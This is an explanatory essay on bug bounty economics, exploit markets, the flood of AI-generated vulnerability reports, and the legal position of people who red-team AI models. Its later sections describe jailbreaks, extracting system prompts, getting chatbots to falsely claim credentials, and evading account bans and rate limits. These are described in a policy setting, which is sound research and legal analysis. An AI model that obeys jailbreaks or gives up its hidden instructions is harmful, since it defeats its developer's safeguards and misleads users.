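Google got more flaws for its money than Mozilla did. Google paid $500 for most reports and $10,000 or more for a few, while Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. The chance of a large reward may have attracted people who mostly earned small ones. But Chrome and Firefox also differed in other ways that affect how many flaws outsiders find, and the study left out the time engineers spent on bad reports, which would be a greater burden for a company with fewer engineers than Google.

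Sridhar and Ng used HackerOne's records from August 2014 to January 2020, which cover more than 50,000 valid reports, to test whether higher bounties bring in more reports of flaws. They estimated how the number of valid reports a programme received each month changed with its average bounty, its age, the company's revenue and other factors. The price elasticity was between 0.1 and 0.2 for the typical programme, so a 10% rise in bounties brought 1 to 2% more valid reports. A company that doubled its bounties could expect 7 to 15% more. For the median programme, which got four valid reports a month, that is one extra report every two to four months.

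Researchers concluded that small companies can run useful bounties without paying much. A company's revenue and fame made almost no difference to how many reports it received. Programmes in the oldest quarter received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than those in the youngest quarter, probably because hunters had already found the easy flaws.

The elasticity estimate is less reliable than it looks because the data didn't include how severe the flaws were. A company that raised its bounties and got the same number of reports, all of them more serious, would seem to have gained nothing. Sridhar and Ng admit they probably underestimated the effect of price. HackerOne's managers also told them that the best hackers respond to money, while eager newcomers hardly respond to it. Ng worked for HackerOne, which had an interest in the finding that even low bounties work.

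Hunters themselves rate money highest among the benefits of bounties. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them about bounties, had 159 rate the resulting 54 factors and interviewed 24. It used the ratings to calculate a "worth" for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates one factor above another is the first one's worth divided by the sum of the two. Money has a worth of 0.191, learning 0.170 and reputation 0.048, so a hunter would rate money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time.

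This is compatible with a low elasticity. Hunters who want to earn money still have to find flaws, and doubling the bounty doesn't create more of them. When choosing between programmes, the hunters ranked scope above reward, mostly because a wide scope gives them more places to look. One interviewee preferred a programme without huge bounties because they knew it well and so found more bugs to submit.

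Bounty hunters complained most about companies replying slowly or not at all, followed by rewards lower than they expected, often because someone had downgraded the flaw. Unclear scope, poor support from the platform and duplicate reports came next. Fear of legal threats ranked fifteenth out of 16, but hunters still cared about legal protection, ranking a safe harbour fourth among the benefits and fifth among the reasons for choosing a programme.

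The survey also shows that few people live off bounties. Of the respondents who gave their yearly bounty income, 90 earned less than $30,000 and only 12 earned $75,000 or more. Most spent under 20 hours a week hunting, and the largest group lived in South Asia, where a few hundred dollars buys more than in California. According to a figure Sridhar and Ng cite, 7% of hackers account for nearly 40% of valid reports. Bounties have given a small group of top hunters a full-time living, and a much larger group a side income, some training and perhaps a way into a salaried security job.

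### Piecework and silence

In *Bounty Everything*, a study based on interviews with hackers, Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens call bug bounty work piecework. Companies take in people from all over the world but don't give them the job security or access that regular security staff have. Ellis and Stevens warn that under badly designed bounties, "a global pool of insecure workers" can end up supporting companies that rush out unfinished products and fix them later.

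The hunter carries nearly all the risk, because the company pays only for valid flaws that nobody has already reported. Suppose, using invented odds, that she spends 20 hours on a site, has a 30% chance of finding a valid flaw and loses a third of her finds to people who reported them first. She would be paid for one attempt in five. With a bounty of $800, which Sridhar and Ng give as the median, she can expect $160 per attempt, or $8 an hour. A real hunter can't calculate this beforehand because she doesn't know how many flaws there are or who else is looking.

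Ellis and Stevens also pointed to rules and non-disclosure agreements that stop hunters from publishing. A finder outside a bounty programme can threaten to publish if the vendor is slow, but one who has accepted a programme's terms may have given up that threat for a few hundred dollars, or for nothing if the company rejects her report.

Uber used such terms to hide a crime. In November 2016 two hackers told its chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, that they had copied its data and wanted a six-figure sum. They had records of 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driving licence numbers. Uber's bounty normally paid no more than $10,000, but the company sent them $100,000 in bitcoin through HackerOne and had them sign non-disclosure agreements which falsely said they had taken no data. Sullivan didn't tell the US Federal Trade Commission about the breach, although it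 was investigating Uber's security at the time.

New managers made the breach public a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2025, rejecting his argument that the agreements had authorised the break-in after the fact. A company therefore can't make a past break-in count as authorised research by calling its payment to the hackers a bounty.

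People who run bounties can fairly reply that Uber's payment was a ransom, whereas a genuine bounty buys a description of a flaw from someone who avoided taking other people's data. Some programmes also let researchers publish their findings. Evans says that Google put no restrictions on publication when it started Chrome's bounty programme, and that it paid extra for good write-ups. Dai Zovi argues for payment more broadly, because a stranger who sends in an unrequested report has no lawyer and may be sued, while a bounty invites the report and creates something like a contract.

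Akgul and colleagues' survey of bug hunters gives the programmes some support. Hunters ranked limits on publishing only fourteenth among 16 challenges, and stress and uncertainty eighth. They ranked flexible work fifth among ten benefits, just above help with a career. But many valued published reports highly because they learned new methods from them, so a hunter who doesn't mind signing away her own right to publish still loses if everybody does it. The survey also missed most of the people who had given up on bounties or never managed to start. And hunters can only judge how silence harms them, while in the Uber case it harmed passengers and drivers, who had never agreed to it.

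### Buyers who want the flaw to last

A bounty pays for a flaw so that somebody can fix it. Brokers, spyware companies and governments pay for flaws that they or their customers intend to use, and these are worth money only while the vendor doesn't know about them. Adamski says that such buyers could offer $10,000 or $100,000 when Mozilla paid hundreds of dollars, but the seller had to promise not to tell anyone else and do a lot of work to turn the flaw into a reliable exploit. Buyers often pay in instalments that stop if the vendor patches the flaw, so the seller has a reason to hope that users stay exposed.

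The market was already an open secret by the time of the cardboard sign. In a 2007 paper, Miller described selling an exploit for a Linux program to a US government agency for $50,000. The French company VUPEN, which sold exploits to governments, sent a team to Pwn2Own, and in 2012 its founder, Chaouki Bekrar, said he wouldn't give Google the details of an attack on Chrome even for $1 million. His next company, Zerodium, published a price list, and by 2019 it was offering up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything. The largest bounties have since reached similar amounts. In October 2025, Apple raised its highest standard award to $2 million for the kind of attack that spyware companies use.

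A hunter who finds an ordinary flaw in a shop's login page has no such choice, because governments have little use for it. Criminals might buy it, but Dai Zovi points out that the seller would become an accomplice of people who may be dangerous. Sridhar and Ng found weak evidence that hackers sell some flaws illegally instead of reporting them. Financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in most other industries, perhaps because hackers could sell flaws in banks for more elsewhere, or because banks have better security.

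Governments argue that they need exploits to spy on terrorists and hostile states, and the United States has a procedure for deciding which flaws to keep and which to report. That decision depends largely on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 privately held exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public, and in a given year outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. At that rate, reporting a flaw protects users from few other attackers. Amini saw more overlap among the people who sold to iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, and remembers three researchers in different parts of the world sending in the same bug at about the same time. AI has probably made the 5.7% figure too low for 2026, for the reasons that led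 Project Zero to shorten its deadlines.

Stockpiled exploits can also leak. The US National Security Agency kept EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows, for years. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to shut down computers in British hospitals. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at a US defence contractor that made exploits for Western governments, pleaded guilty to stealing eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker.

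### The flood

Bounties worked as long as finding a plausible flaw took effort, and in 2025 chatbots removed most of that effort. Suppose a chatbot writes a convincing report in five minutes, and the report has a 1% chance of winning $500. Its user can expect to earn $5 per report, or $60 an hour, while the careful hunter above makes $8 an hour. A triager who needs an hour to check each of these reports would spend an average of 100 hours to find one genuine flaw.

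A small team maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that has billions of copies in phones, cars and other devices. Its bug bounty began in April 2019 and paid from about $500 for a minor flaw to almost $5,000 for a serious one. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, called the bounty "an astounding success" in *curl bug-bounty stats*. But in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), he reported that about 20% of the submissions his team received that year were AI-generated junk and only about 5% described a real vulnerability.

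According to LWN, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. In January 2026 he gave up and announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that he was ending the program, which had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

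Curl's awards had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software that Moussouris helped to start with $100,000 of Microsoft's money. The fund had paid out more than $1.5 million, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. It gave 80% of each reward to the finder and 20% to the project for fixing the flaw. On 27 March 2026 it stopped accepting submissions, saying that AI had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them. Other projects lost their bounties as a result. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says that the volunteer-run project has no budget of its own for rewards but will still accept reports.

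Google could afford to pay bounties but couldn't keep up with checking the reports. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the company stopped accepting reports of product flaws under its bounty for open-source software from 1 October 2026. The bounty had offered between $100 and $31,337. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of a rising number of automated submissions were invalid. Google still accepts reports about the security of that software's supply chain, and it pointed hunters towards a scheme that pays for patches. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, was amused that the company had spent much of the year praising AI for finding bugs.

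GitHub kept its bounty open but made it harder for newcomers. In May it began to insist on a working proof of concept, and to send merchandise instead of money for reports that led to a small improvement but showed no serious risk. It had no objection to AI tools as long as a person checked the output. In July GitHub (2026) announced a permanent invitation-only tier, with these rates for reports from 27 July:

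| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rates to at most half their previous level, when a critical flaw earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). To qualify for an invitation to the VIP tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Researchers without a high enough HackerOne score can make up to four submissions while they establish a record.

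If Sridhar and Ng's elasticity still held, halving the public bounties would reduce valid reports to GitHub's public program by only about 7 to 13%, and the higher rates for invited researchers might keep the experts who do care about pay. But the study's data ends in 2020, before anyone could produce reports this quickly. The limit of four submissions probably reduces junk reports more than the lower rates do, since even $250 is good pay for five minutes' work. The limit also makes the field a little more like the closed circle of incident responders in the early 1990s, though a stranger can still get in by finding one serious flaw.

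Curl's experience after it stopped paying is harder to interpret. Stenberg moved its reports to GitHub's own system, decided that this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (*curl security moves again*, 2026). The junk reports then disappeared. By April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them written with AI, and 15 to 16% described real vulnerabilities (*High-Quality Chaos*, 2026). Ending the bounty can't be the whole explanation, because AI models had improved and maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. Yet GitHub and Google, which still paid, were complaining of invalid reports months after curl's had stopped, so money probably did attract people who were only guessing.

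Good reports were more tiring than bad ones, because the team has to patch each real flaw, write an advisory and find out when the mistake entered the code. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg said that curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. He spent almost all his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. None of the recent flaws was severe, and curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023.

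Curl gets these reports without paying for them, so a bounty may no longer be the best use of money for similar projects. Some companies have started paying to check reports and fix bugs instead. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects. Stenberg would like the companies that build curl into their products to pay for more developers, but he doesn't expect many to do so.

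## AI red-teaming without legal protection

A company that opens a bug bounty gives strangers permission to attack whatever is in scope. AI developers also invited people to attack their models, and governments praised the practice, but developers' standing permission for strangers seldom covered the models' answers.

### A contest with White House support

AI developers took up the term "red-teaming" around 2022, when Anthropic and DeepMind, among others, published work on attacking their own language models. The term soon spread to uninvited testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) uses it for outsiders' tests of released systems, with or without the developer's consent.

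The best-known early exercise, held at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023, did have the developers' consent. Visitors could attack chatbots from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the contest, and Scale AI built the platform. SeedAI also flew in 220 students from 18 states.

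Each contestant had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks and could win an Nvidia graphics card, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) compares the format to the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with tasks on false information, privacy and harm to society. In one task, contestants had to get a model to claim a qualification it couldn't have, such as being a licensed therapist. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* reports that others involved political misinformation, demographic bias and chatbots claiming to be sentient.

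According to CyberScoop, the contest revealed wide gaps in the models' safety systems and suggested that it would be hard to build an industry around testing them. The organisers' 2024 report didn't claim to settle how common such failures were, and it couldn't have, because people who are trying to make a chatbot fail will see more failures than ordinary users do. The contest gave participants little practice in reporting what they found. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a smaller exercise, at DEF CON in 2024, that focused on reporting. Participants all used the same open-source testing tool to report flaws in a single model, instead of hunting for prompts that would work on several models, as in the earlier contest.

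In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove, a White House science official, called the 2023 contest in Las Vegas the first public event of its kind. AI red-teamers had the White House's support within nine months of ChatGPT's release, whereas hackers had waited four and a half years after Bugtraq opened before senators praised the L0pht. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidelines for red-teaming, and the EU's AI Act later required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to describe their adversarial testing. But contestants could still lose their own accounts if they made the same requests at home.

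### What the terms forbid

An AI developer's usage policy usually forbids many requests that are legal. The terms of service make that policy part of a contract, so the developer can close the account of anyone who breaches it, or sue them. Testers can hardly avoid a breach, because finding out whether a chatbot will write hate speech, for example, requires asking it to.

Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024 the terms of most leading AI developers prohibited jailbreaks and other common testing methods. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect them. They described the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown with the scientist Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator had what the two called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him. He opened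 two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned those too and kept his subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights.

A ban can disrupt more than one of a researcher's projects, because he may need the same account for all his other work. Many researchers therefore preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers. Others waited to see what happened to the first person who tried something, or chose milder topics than the ones that worried them most. Some shared their findings only with friends because they didn't know whether they were allowed to publish.

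Longpre and colleagues drew this account from informal conversations among themselves and their peers, who were campaigning for a change, so it probably overrepresents bad experiences. But they point out that it also leaves out everyone whom the terms had deterred from testing at all. The account shows that the problem existed but gives little indication of how often it arose.

It's also unclear whether sending a forbidden prompt can be a computer crime. Under *Van Buren*, someone who logs in to a chatbot with his own password seems to have authorized access, though the Supreme Court left open whether a contract could change that. A researcher who returns under a new account after a ban is in a weaker position, because the developer has already told him to stay out. Longpre and colleagues thought that a developer could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to sue someone for using a model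 in an unintended way, though they admitted that the legal analysis was complicated. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright case and accused the newspaper of having "hacked" ChatGPT to get evidence for it. OpenAI made no hacking claim of its own, but researchers could see that a developer was ready to call prompting hacking.

The US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not charging good-faith researchers may not protect AI red-teamers, because it covers the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot's racist answer may be neither. Some tests also carry a legal risk that no developer can remove. In some countries, it is a crime to knowingly use an image generator to make certain kinds of images, whatever the reason.

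### Protection from lawsuits and from bans

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had bug bounties and safe harbours, but these covered conventional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed signs of having an appeals process. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although it remained unclear what these terms included.

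The paper proposes two separate commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers, declares their work authorised and waives any terms that would forbid it. This closely follows the standard statement HackerOne wrote for security research in 2022. This protection would cover any behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, and the developer could no longer be the only judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to hear appeals and to restore accounts it closed by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results could hurt the company.

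Security researchers rarely needed a promise that they would keep their access. SnoSoft could study HP's Tru64 on its own machine, so HP had to threaten legal action to get an exploit taken down. Most leading AI models run only on their developers' computers, so a developer can stop a researcher by closing their account, without going to court.

In return, the researcher would accept duties much like those in a software company's disclosure policy. He must

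- test only the systems in scope,
- report flaws promptly,
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would be illegal,
- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users, and
- stop if he comes across other people's data, report it at once and delete his copies.

These duties are specific about how he must handle a stranger's personal data, but vaguer about how he must handle a dangerous answer he obtained on purpose, which is the more likely problem when he tests a chatbot.

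The paper came out in March 2024 with an open letter, which the Knight First Amendment Institute announced in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. More than 350 people signed the letter. It asked for a legal safe harbour and for independent reviewers to decide which researchers get access, so that companies would no longer choose their own evaluators (DailyAI, *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations*, 2024). In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reminded companies that they had made a commitment to the White House in July 2023 on reports from outsiders. They also pointed out that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research. A later Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

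### The Copyright Office's refusal

Some researchers and their allies had meanwhile asked the US government for an exemption from section 1201, the ban on bypassing technical locks. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the arguments. The original petitioner, Weiss, wanted an exemption for people studying bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked for it to cover other harmful output too. HackerOne, the policy group OpenPolicy and several of the academics behind the open letter also supported a broader exemption, which they eventually described as covering "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of such work.

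The App Association, the organisations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners opposed the petition. None of the AI developers whose terms had prompted it did so under its own name. The disc organisations feared that an exemption for any device containing AI would let people break the locks on disc players. The copyright owners said that the petition didn't identify any lock that researchers needed to bypass. In their view the real obstacle was the developers' terms of service, and the Copyright Office had no power to excuse a breach of contract.

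The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, largely accepted this last argument. She agreed that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but in October 2024 she recommended refusing the exemption. The supporters had described three barriers on AI services, and she thought researchers could get round each without breaking section 1201.

| Barrier | How researchers get round it | Why section 1201 probably doesn't apply |
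|---|---|---|
| Account bans | They open a new account or borrow a colleague's | Most courts have held that using a valid password isn't bypassing a lock, even without permission |
| Limits on how fast a user may send requests | They wait longer between requests or change their Internet address | Waiting complies with the limit, and changing address doesn't defeat a lock that controls access |
| Safeguards against harmful answers | They write jailbreaks or train the model further | A lock has to require something like a password, but countless ordinary prompts get through the safeguards |

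She added that a jailbreak, however clever, reaches the model the same way as any other prompt. It may defeat a safeguard's purpose without disabling the safeguard.

The supporters also had little evidence that section 1201 had stopped anyone. They cited *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreaks that mostly left out Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated failed attempts led to account suspensions. But *Masterkey* didn't mention a fear of being sued. They also cited Southen, who had finished his project on new accounts without Midjourney threatening him under section 1201. The Register concluded that researchers had trouble because companies controlled the systems they wanted to test, and that an exemption wouldn't change this.

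The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the Copyright Office on these requests, disagreed in part. The agency thought section 1201 would apply if a researcher used a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives the model), and it supported an exemption. It also suggested that the existing exemption for security research might cover a biased answer as a kind of "security flaw". The Register rejected both ideas. She would also have been reluctant to let people bypass locks on other companies' servers, since the owners would have to pay for the computing.

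The Copyright Office's refusal to exempt AI security research was better for researchers than it looked. Suzy Wilson of the Office explained in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201", so the refusal was not a judgement on it. If a developer threatened a researcher under section 1201, the researcher could now cite the Office's view that jailbreaking probably doesn't violate it. The Register of Copyrights even worried that granting an exemption would suggest that everyone outside it was breaking the law. But she based her view on what she called a thin record, and courts don't have to follow it. It also doesn't affect account bans, contracts or computer crime law. She suggested that Congress might wish to act.

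The next of these three-yearly proceedings is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petitions for new or expanded exemptions fall into ten classes, and supporters must file evidence by 7 December 2026. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, so the exemption for security research should continue until October 2030. Anyone who again requests an exemption for AI research will need a better example than in 2024, ideally a project that someone abandoned because of section 1201 and not because their account was closed.

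### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI

HackerOne had also asked the Justice Department to explain how its 2022 policy applied to AI. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She thought that, without further guidance from the department, companies should offer protection themselves. On 20 January 2026 HackerOne (2026) published a statement that its customers could adopt for this purpose, with or without its older safe harbour for security research.

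A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* declares that good-faith AI research on its systems is authorised. It promises not to sue researchers or report them to the authorities, even if they bypass technical protections, and to exempt them from terms that would interfere with the research. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will, at the researcher's request, make known that they acted in good faith. The statement defines such research to cover any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", so it would include a racist answer as well as a stolen password. This removes much of the doubt that the Justice Department's wording left.

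Researchers have to report their findings to the company while its programme is active. They may lose the protection if they withhold findings until someone pays them, do unnecessary damage, copy sensitive data, or use the system to build a competing product. The ban on building competing products is new to AI and makes sense, because a rival can train a model on another model's answers. But it could cause trouble for an honest researcher who trains a small model on such answers to study them, and then starts a company.

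The statement applies only to systems that the company owns or controls. Suppose a bank adopts it for a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's model. The bank can promise not to sue a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot, but the model's supplier has made no such promise, and its terms may forbid the jailbreak. HackerOne had raised the reverse case with the Copyright Office, in which a model's developer welcomes research but the companies that run copies of the model don't. In either case, the researcher needs permission from two companies and may not know who the second one is.

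HackerOne's statement also offers less protection against account bans than Longpre and colleagues asked for. It exempts researchers from a company's terms "on a limited basis", and the company doesn't promise to keep their accounts open, hear appeals or restore access. A researcher could still argue that the company shouldn't close his account for breaking terms it exempted him from. The statement would protect researchers well against lawsuits but less well against suspensions, even though no AI developer is known to have sued good-faith testers, while several have suspended their accounts.

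Companies that adopt the statement can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles. Neither HackerOne's announcement nor CyberScoop's report of the launch names a company that had adopted it. The announcement lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but customers don't have to adopt the statement. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of research on their own systems. OpenAI chose outside red-teamers from among applicants, some of whom might work for it only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed only the steps needed to prove a vulnerability, and asked researchers to agree with the company on when to publish. Neither company commented on HackerOne's proposal.

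### Researchers and people who pose as them

Developers have good reason to be careful about promising not to ban researchers. Someone who wants help making a poison can claim to be a researcher, and his prompts may look exactly like a real researcher's. If that claim were enough to keep an account open, misusers would make it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that the hard part of a technical safe harbour is telling researchers from misusers at a reasonable cost to the developer.

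A legal safe harbour avoids this difficulty because a court or the company can look back at what the person did. A misuser who never reported a flaw and sold what he learned would get no protection. A ban, however, is meant to prevent the next harmful answer. If a developer leaves a suspicious account open while it investigates, it may identify a misuser only after he has what he wanted.

Account bans probably hinder honest researchers more than determined criminals. Criminals can open accounts under false names and don't want to publish, while researchers put their own names on their results and may need the same service again. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers may avoid studying the weaknesses that attackers are using.

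"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two ways to protect legitimate researchers from losing their accounts. The first is to have universities or non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, codes that identify who is sending requests to a model, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organisation and hold it responsible. Meta had already used an intermediary in this way when it gave academics access to data on its users through the University of Michigan. The second is for the developer to keep closing suspicious accounts but explain its decisions and offer an appeal, preferably to an independent reviewer.

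Vetting is safer for the developer, but it favours people with institutions behind them. The L0pht would have struggled to find a university to vouch for it in 1997, and developers might accept only partners they expected to be friendly, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. An appeal is open to anyone, but researchers lose access while they wait and may have to show unpublished results to the company they are criticising. Vetting seems worth these drawbacks where a single answer could help someone kill people. It is harder to justify for testing whether a chatbot is prejudiced or an image generator copies films, because a misuser would gain little from keeping an account open a few more days. A quick appeal would probably be enough in those cases.

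## Whether a model's flaw is like a software vulnerability

A researcher who keeps his account still has to decide when to publish what he finds. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed would usually have him wait 90 days, which gives a software vendor time to write a patch. But if nobody knows how to patch a model's flaw, attackers could exploit it just as easily when he publishes after 90 days as on the day he found it.

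### The case for one field

Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of red-teaming in computer security. Attackers take the easiest way into an AI product, through either the model or the ordinary software around it, so a team that tests only one will miss attacks on the other.

Few red teams test for both model flaws and software vulnerabilities. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. All the AI papers described someone exploiting an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. However, the AI papers left out stages that are routine in security, such as agreeing on the terms of a test beforehand. The security field has already adapted to cloud computing and Internet-connected devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect that extending its institutions to AI would be cheaper than building new ones.

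They don't think a lack of fixes sets AI apart. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for traffic, is insecure by design and too entrenched to replace. Engineers manage both by blocking particular attacks where they can, making others harder and adding further layers of defence. The same approach could work for a chatbot, for example if a bank that can't make its chatbot trustworthy prevents it from moving money.

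People who disagree want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and separate bounties with their own rules. They worry that security's procedures would force the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that AI vulnerabilities don't differ in kind from software vulnerabilities, even if the systems do. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that one team should probably look for both AI and software flaws, since attackers use both. It doesn't follow that the team should publish both on the same schedule.

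### The case against borrowing the rules

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against copying computer security's publication practices. They began with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released them gradually and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

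Its critics also drew comparisons with software security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two students at Brown University who replicated the model, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, published his own team's model in full and argued that researchers need access to such tools to guard against them, as security researchers do.

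Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments relied on facts about software. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so they learn less from its publication. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more than defenders. It most helps people who are skilled enough to use a method but could not have discovered it.

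In one of their examples, a computer security researcher showed in 2003 that someone with an ordinary key to a large building could work out its master key. He admitted that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had applied the customs of computer security, where repairs are cheap, to a field where they are expensive.

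Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like locks than software, because its misuse often exploits social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. The fraud relied on people's trust in familiar voices, a habit too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases and more often than publishing software flaws does.

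Shevlane and Dafoe, however, were writing about research that gives people a new tool, not about reports that a particular product is faulty. They consider technology that does harm by accident only in an appendix, where they note that developers may then be able to repair the technology itself. Their argument therefore applies to jailbreaks only by inference, and the fit is imperfect. A jailbreak resembles the master key because nobody has a complete fix. But if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer can change it for everyone at once, and Shevlane and Dafoe count such central control in favour of publication.

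The two arguments are largely compatible. An AI red team could adopt security's planning and rules of engagement and still publish less than security researchers do, by an amount that depends on the flaw.

### Where the flaws differ

The owner of an online shop and a researcher who gets past its login page will agree that the page is broken. People also agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but they agree much less about when it is too flattering or which political statements count as extremism. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if people widely agree that it is undesirable.

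Anyone who repeats the steps in a good software vulnerability report will normally see the same failure. A chatbot, however, usually picks its words partly at random, so an input that gets a forbidden answer once may get a refusal the next time. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend tests designed for uncertain behaviour, including randomised tests. A developer needs to know how often an attack works, which a single screenshot can't show.

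Security has findings that are hard to check, too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other is a faster way to attack a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result is harder to check. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but an expert may still have to make sure that the theorem states the right thing.

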